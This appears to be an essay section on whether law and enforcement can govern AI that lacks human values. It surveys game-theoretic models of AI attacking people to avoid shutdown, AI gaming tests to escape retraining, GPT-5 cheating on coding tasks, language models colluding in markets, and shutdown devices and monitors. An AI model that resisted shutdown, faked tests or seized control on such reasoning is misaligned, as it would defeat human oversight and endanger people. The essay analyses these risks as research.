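### A lawgiver less capable than the governed

In Clohesy's account, the devils have a lawgiver wiser than they are. But people would make the laws for superhuman AI, and they would know less than the AI they had to govern.

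Hume describes a similar difficulty. He imagines a rational creature who knows nothing of human nature and has to choose rules of property for people. It would first think of giving the most to the most virtuous. Hume thinks this rule would work if an infinitely intelligent being applied it, but would destroy a human society, because virtue is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. He concludes that lawmakers must understand the nature and situation of the people they govern. Human lawmakers know a good deal about greed and fear from their own experience, but they have no such knowledge of an AI, so they might choose a rule that seemed sensible and find out too late that it was disastrous.

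A lawgiver does not have to be cleverer than everyone he governs. A chess arbiter can enforce the rules on a grandmaster who would easily beat him, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise an illegal move. An inspector can check a power limit on a data centre by reading a meter, without knowing what the computers are calculating. The difference in ability matters most when recognising a violation takes as much skill as committing one. Simple rules can therefore work despite a large gap in capability, while rules that require difficult judgements would fail at a much smaller one. But simple rules leave a lot of conduct uncovered. The inspector might read the meter correctly and still miss a harmful plan that used very little power.

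Developers also have an advantage over Kant's lawgiver, who must govern the devils as they are. Developers can test an AI before they release it and retrain it if they dislike the results. This advantage shrinks as the AI gets better at recognising tests, because it can then behave well in them to avoid being retrained, just as a devil obeys the law in front of a policeman to avoid punishment.

To keep up with AI, lawmakers could use it to help them write and interpret the rules. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might produce laws so complex that people could not understand them, or challenge a decision, without an AI's help.

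### Losing control without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions cannot work without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They think most people underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

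A government has to worry about people who can stop working or refuse to carry out orders. That worry is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could have a similar effect in every country by generating most of the tax revenue and replacing most police officers and soldiers.

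Suppose a selfish government collects 100 coins a year, of which 80 come from taxes on its citizens' work. Abolishing elections would save it 10 coins in concessions to voters, but the resulting strikes and emigration would halve what citizens pay. It would lose 40 coins to save 10, so it keeps the elections. Years later, AI companies pay 95 of the 100 coins and citizens pay the other 5. The same strikes and emigration would now cost the government only 2.5 coins, so it would abolish elections.

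This would end the arrangement in which citizens and officials keep each other in check. It would also undermine Kant's reason for expecting republics to be peaceful, which is that citizens must fight and pay for the wars they approve. If machines did the fighting and AI companies paid, citizens could approve a war as lightly as a king does.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear a neighbour that has replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues add that solving the problem in one place can move it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, citizens keep an income but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. They might grow richer for years while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them, and they could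 no longer afford food or land.

Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending was about 70 per cent of American national income when they wrote, and that payments for labour had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. These figures show how much the economy still relied on people, but not that this dependence is ending. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of output that AI produces and the share of major company decisions that it makes, which would be more direct evidence of whether it is.

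Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave out what people do when they feel threatened. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a collapse. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it, and that both describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

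Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The belief that superhuman AI is coming could therefore cause major conflict before it arrives. He calls this a *social singularity* and thinks it could stop, reverse or redirect the spread of AI.

Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that events will go as smoothly as the gradual scenarios suggest. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and act together to stop it. They argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but not to expect them to succeed.

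People are most likely to get guarantees that will hold after their work is no longer needed while employers and governments still depend on it. A general strike can bring down a government that needs workers, but it would achieve little once machines did nearly all the work. This could happen without superhuman AI, because employers need only find AI cheaper than people for most jobs.

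## Could AI be governed by law without sharing human values?

Law could govern AI that does not share human values if the AI expected to gain more by keeping the law than by breaking it, and if someone reliable enforced it. Several writers have proposed such arrangements since 2009. They argue much as Kant did, but start from economics, game theory, computer science and other theories of government. Most of their proposals can do without good will in the AI only while people can still resist it or have something it wants, and several also rely on honest enforcers.

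### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson came closest to Kant's claim in a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*. He compares people in a world of vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mostly cares that the inhabitants are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". If the robots use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their savings, however strange the robots' world becomes.

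Like Kant, Hanson asks for lawful behaviour and leaves motives aside, but he reasons from the retiree's interests and not from Kant's theory of the state. His comparison leaves out that younger people have a reason to protect pensions, because they expect to grow old themselves. Robots will never become human, so they lack that reason and could lawfully vote to tax human savings away.

Robots might still leave human property alone to avoid quarrels over it, but that protection depends on how much people own. Suppose such quarrels would cost the robots 2 per cent of all wealth. Robbing people would then leave the robots worse off if people owned 1 per cent, but better off if they owned 30 per cent. People would therefore be safest owning a small share, though in a very rich world that might be plenty.

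Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, identifies what would decide whether a powerful AI kept such a bargain. It would compare the value of cooperating, *C*, with the value of attacking and winning, *W*, or attacking and losing, *L*. If *s* is its chance of success, it attacks when

*sW* + (1 − *s*)*L* > *C*.

The earlier example of an AI that can trade for 3 coins a round, or seize control and take 5, illustrates this. Shulman suggests two ways to make an attack less attractive if nobody can build reliably safe AI.

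One option is to build AI whose demands are easy to satisfy. An AI with no use for more than 3 coins a round gains nothing by taking 5. But it might still seize control to protect its supply. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that people will refuse to trade at all, trade is worth 18 coins to it instead of 30. Seizing control, if certain to succeed, is worth more than that, at 20 coins (30 minus a cost of 10).

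The other option is for people to commit to a better bargain. If they paid 4 coins a round, trade would be worth 40 to the AI, as much as an attack certain to succeed. But the AI must believe that they will keep paying, and people who find the bargain expensive have a reason to stop.

The first remedy goes beyond law, because developers would be choosing what the AI wants, whereas Kant's lawgiver has to take the devils' desires as they are. This remedy still does not require good will, since an AI with modest demands may care nothing for people.

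### Rights that would make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making the bargain credible by giving AI some legal rights. Their proposal covers AI that can plan, has goals people do not want it to have, and is powerful enough to be dangerous. Their argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing other goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have a reason to strike sooner. Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature, a term they take from Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, and give it these payoffs, with the AI's first:

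| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The numbers are the same as the two farmers', multiplied by 1,000. The farmers could punish a theft in the next season, but an attack here aims to disable the other side permanently, so the side attacked may never be able to punish it.

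Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might be more promising. In one version of the game, people still exploit the AI but must treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. People keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side would gain by changing its strategy.

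This peace depends on the exact numbers. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only that much to share with the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division would satisfy both. The AI would also doubt that people would respect a right that costs them money. If people expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

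Contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. Without a court, a sale resembles the farmers' game, since the buyer would like to keep both the goods and his money. If a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages, both sides do best by keeping it, and each gains 3. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. After 1,667 such trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

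The AI would also need the right to sue anyone who harmed it and the right to own property, since otherwise its developer could take what it earned. Corporations already have such rights, although they too pursue their own goals. But a contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Rights to own property and make contracts would also let courts punish AI. A court cannot fine an AI that owns nothing, but an AI with money and contracts has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore think AI must have rights before legal duties can influence it.

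### When would trade be worth more than war?

The argument works only if the AI is strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to defeat them with little loss to itself. It also requires that people have something to sell that the AI values, and that neither side can know in advance which trade will be the last, just as the farmers could not know which season would be their last. Salib and Goldstein accept that if the AI is too strong, "we are dead either way," whether or not people grant it rights.

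They count a gain in the distant future as equal to one today, and say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic. If the AI gives each trade *δ* times the weight of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000.

Frequent trade can solve this. An AI that values next year 95 per cent as much as this year would need at least 86 such trades a year, which is few for a system with thousands of customers. The assumption that a victor will never get more than the 5,000 is harder to justify, because an AI that had seized the world's factories could keep producing with them. Trade is the better choice only if the AI would lose something by doing without people.

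Salib and Goldstein think AI might gain from trading with people, even if it could do every job better than they can, because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of work. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring one. An AI with more valuable uses for its computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines.

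This depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of advanced chips, which people do not need to live, can pay people in energy or medicines. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The same could happen with land. Suppose keeping a worker alive takes 3 units of some resource a day, and his work saves the AI 2. Any wage he could live on would be more than his work saves, so the AI would not want to pay it.

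Even when peace benefits both sides, its terms may be harsh. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that either side is equally likely to win and that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, leaving the rest to the winner. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting and should prefer any peace that gives it more. If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 72 per cent from war and people only 8. Both could still gain from peace, but people might have to accept as little as 9 per cent. Kant wanted citizens to be equal under the law, and a bargain based on strength does not provide that equality.

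Fear could also prevent a profitable peace. Contract rights make lasting trade possible, but a side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well. If lasting trade were worth 6,000, an AI would attack once it thought people were more likely than not to attack. If trade were worth 5,100, a one in eleven chance of an attack would be enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI is still weak. This would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate, because they would be giving up the chance to exploit a weak AI.

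Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and Israelis whom researchers gave the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Another study they cite is titled *The Kantian Peace*, and Kant too expected trade to give peoples an interest in peace. But heavy trade among the European powers did not prevent the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein themselves list among the wars that fear of a rising rival may have caused.

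### Keeping the AI within reach of the law

An AI could also use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed the bargain. Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence. They would also deny it the right to privacy and the right to copy itself freely. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since a violation might do no harm until it was too late.

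Inspectors would have to find such violations early, because a fine will not deter an AI that expects to become too strong to punish. People could also make an attack riskier for the AI. A shutdown system that worked half the time would reduce a 90 per cent chance of seizing control to 45 per cent. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose, which would probably hurt an AI more than it would hurt people.

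None of this requires good will in the AI. But somebody has to run the courts, and the AI might be able to outbid people for a selfish judge's verdict. Salib and Goldstein assume that judges and police will generally enforce the law because each expects the others to. The guardian problem shows that this expectation can fail, so their plan needs either honest judges or the expensive checks that a state of devils would need. Their plan also has no substitute for good will in an AI too strong to need people.

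### Superintelligence as a state

Salib and Goldstein treat AI as a single player, but a very capable system might consist of many agents. Elsner argues in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) that such systems are the best candidates for superintelligence in practice, and that they are less new than people suppose, because states also combine many different intelligences to achieve what no individual could. We can therefore study how people have controlled states, rather than having to predict the behaviour of superintelligence from first principles.

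A state has to make its agents serve the people they act for, and a system of many AI agents would have the same problem. Elsner looks for answers in the liberal idea of checks and balances and in the political theorist Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy, more than in Kant. Both ideas describe how the preferences of a state's members limit what it can do. For example, a president who orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and they may refuse.

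The proposal would protect people only if enough members of the system cared about them. Soldiers ordered to carry out a massacre may refuse because they think it wrong, or because the victims are their relatives. AI agents might have neither reason, and they could hold a government they considered legitimate to a policy that ruined people. Checks among agents can stop one agent from taking over, but they do not determine what the agents will do together. The proposal therefore needs either people in positions where they can refuse orders, or agents trained to refuse on people's behalf.

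Elsner also warns that computing could reduce the number of people involved in a state's actions, which would weaken the same check in human governments. He expects competition between states both to drive the development of dangerous AI and to serve as a model for its behaviour.

### Designing markets for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also think that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. Checking each agent separately would then miss what the group could do. They propose *sandbox economies*, in which agents trade with one another under market rules, with audits, reputations and human oversight.

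A sandbox completely sealed off from the outside economy would be useless to people, so *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes sandboxes by their *permeability*, meaning how far events inside can affect the outside economy and vice versa. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise, so designers have to set limits beforehand and make sure they hold. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but that isolation failed.

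Reputation deters cheating only if an agent cannot shed it. In the example of the two farmers, a thief gained 2 extra coins but lost 18 in future trade if his neighbour noticed. If he could return under a new name for 1 coin, he would steal even if his neighbour noticed every theft. An AI agent can easily start again as a fresh copy, so the market needs identities that agents cannot forge or discard.

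### A written rule and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how much enforcement adds to a written rule. They used a *Cournot market*, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Earlier research had found that language models running such companies learned to divide the market between them, even though nobody told them to and they could not talk to each other.

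Two companies can earn more by dividing markets between them than by competing. Suppose both can sell tea and coffee, production costs nothing, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total number of units sold. If they compete in both products, each sells 4 units of tea and 4 of coffee at a price of 4, and earns 32. If one takes tea and the other coffee, each sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, while customers pay 50% more per unit.

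The experiment used six pairings of models, three in which the same model ran both companies and three that combined different models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions:

- In the ungoverned condition, the models had only the incentives of the market.
- In the second condition, the models' instructions also contained a fixed written prohibition on collusion.
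- In the third, a public document listed the possible violations, the penalties and the ways for a company to regain good standing. One program, the Oracle, looked for evidence of collusion in public market results. Another, the Controller, imposed the penalties and recorded them in a log that nobody could alter.

The enforcement programs did not directly change the companies' production decisions, so they could only have an effect by influencing the models' choices. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of simulations without enforcement (about 45 of 90) and 5.6 per cent with it (about 5 of 90). The average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement.

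Kant's devils would have behaved in much the same way. A rule without a penalty would not change their calculation. In the tea and coffee example, a fine above 4 makes competition the better choice if it is sure to be imposed. Clearer written instructions did stop almost all of GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems, but GPT-5 could gain only a score by cheating, whereas collusion in the market brought the companies more profit in every round.

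Enforcement was also easier than it would be in a nation of devils. The evidence was public, so the Oracle did not have to uncover hidden crimes. In public goods games, language models often punished the wrong players, but here a program applied published penalties to recorded conduct. The Oracle and the Controller were not players in the game and had no profits to protect, so they avoided the guardian problem, as the tyre spikes in Hurwicz's car park do. An enforcer that had to judge difficult cases would need to be much more intelligent, and might then acquire aims of its own.

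Cleverer companies might also collude without specialising. The researchers measured collusion by how far the companies specialised and how concentrated each market became. In the tea and coffee example, each company could sell 3 units of each product. The price would again be 6 and each company would again earn 36. A monitor that looked only for specialisation or concentration would miss this, so it would have to check prices as well.

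Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues take their approach from research on *electronic institutions*, which set roles and penalties for programs without relying on what happens inside them. The approach resembles Kant's emphasis on outward conduct. A companion paper by Pierucci and colleagues develops the same approach as a general framework. Markets governed this way can restrain agents that have no good will, but only while the people or programs running the markets remain trustworthy and beyond the agents' influence.

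### Training AI to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), as Salib and Goldstein explain, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train AI to be internally motivated to comply with the law. Salib and Goldstein's own plan instead gives AI external reasons to comply, such as the threat of losing money. An AI successfully trained as O'Keefe and colleagues propose would obey the law even when nobody could catch it disobeying, so a population of such systems would not be a nation of devils.

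Unlike the AIs in the other proposals, a law-following AI could serve as a judge or monitor without selling its decisions, and it would have a reason to keep its bargains even after it became too strong to punish. It would also refuse its owner's order to commit a crime, which an AI trained only to obey its owner would obey.

Respect for law is still not the same as good will, because laws can be unjust. Under a despot, an AI that obeyed every valid statute would help persecute his opponents. It might also use loopholes freely, or lobby for laws that left people with nothing, since neither would be illegal. To avoid this, developers would have to train it to respect the purpose of the law and the people the law protects. It would then share some human values, though it could disagree with people about many others.

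The training might also fail without anyone noticing, if a selfish AI recognised the tests. Such a failure is more dangerous when the AI has many copies. In the earlier model of a state with 1,000 citizens, 850 conscientious people made a crime wave impossible. But if a developer is 85 per cent sure that his training has worked, and all 1,000 copies of his model behave alike, there is a 15 per cent chance that none of them is honest.

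Training different models separately would make them less likely to all fail together. If some did fail, external penalties would give them a selfish reason to obey the law, at least while people could still enforce those penalties. Developers would also need oversight, because whoever trains an AI to follow the law could secretly train it to make an exception for them.
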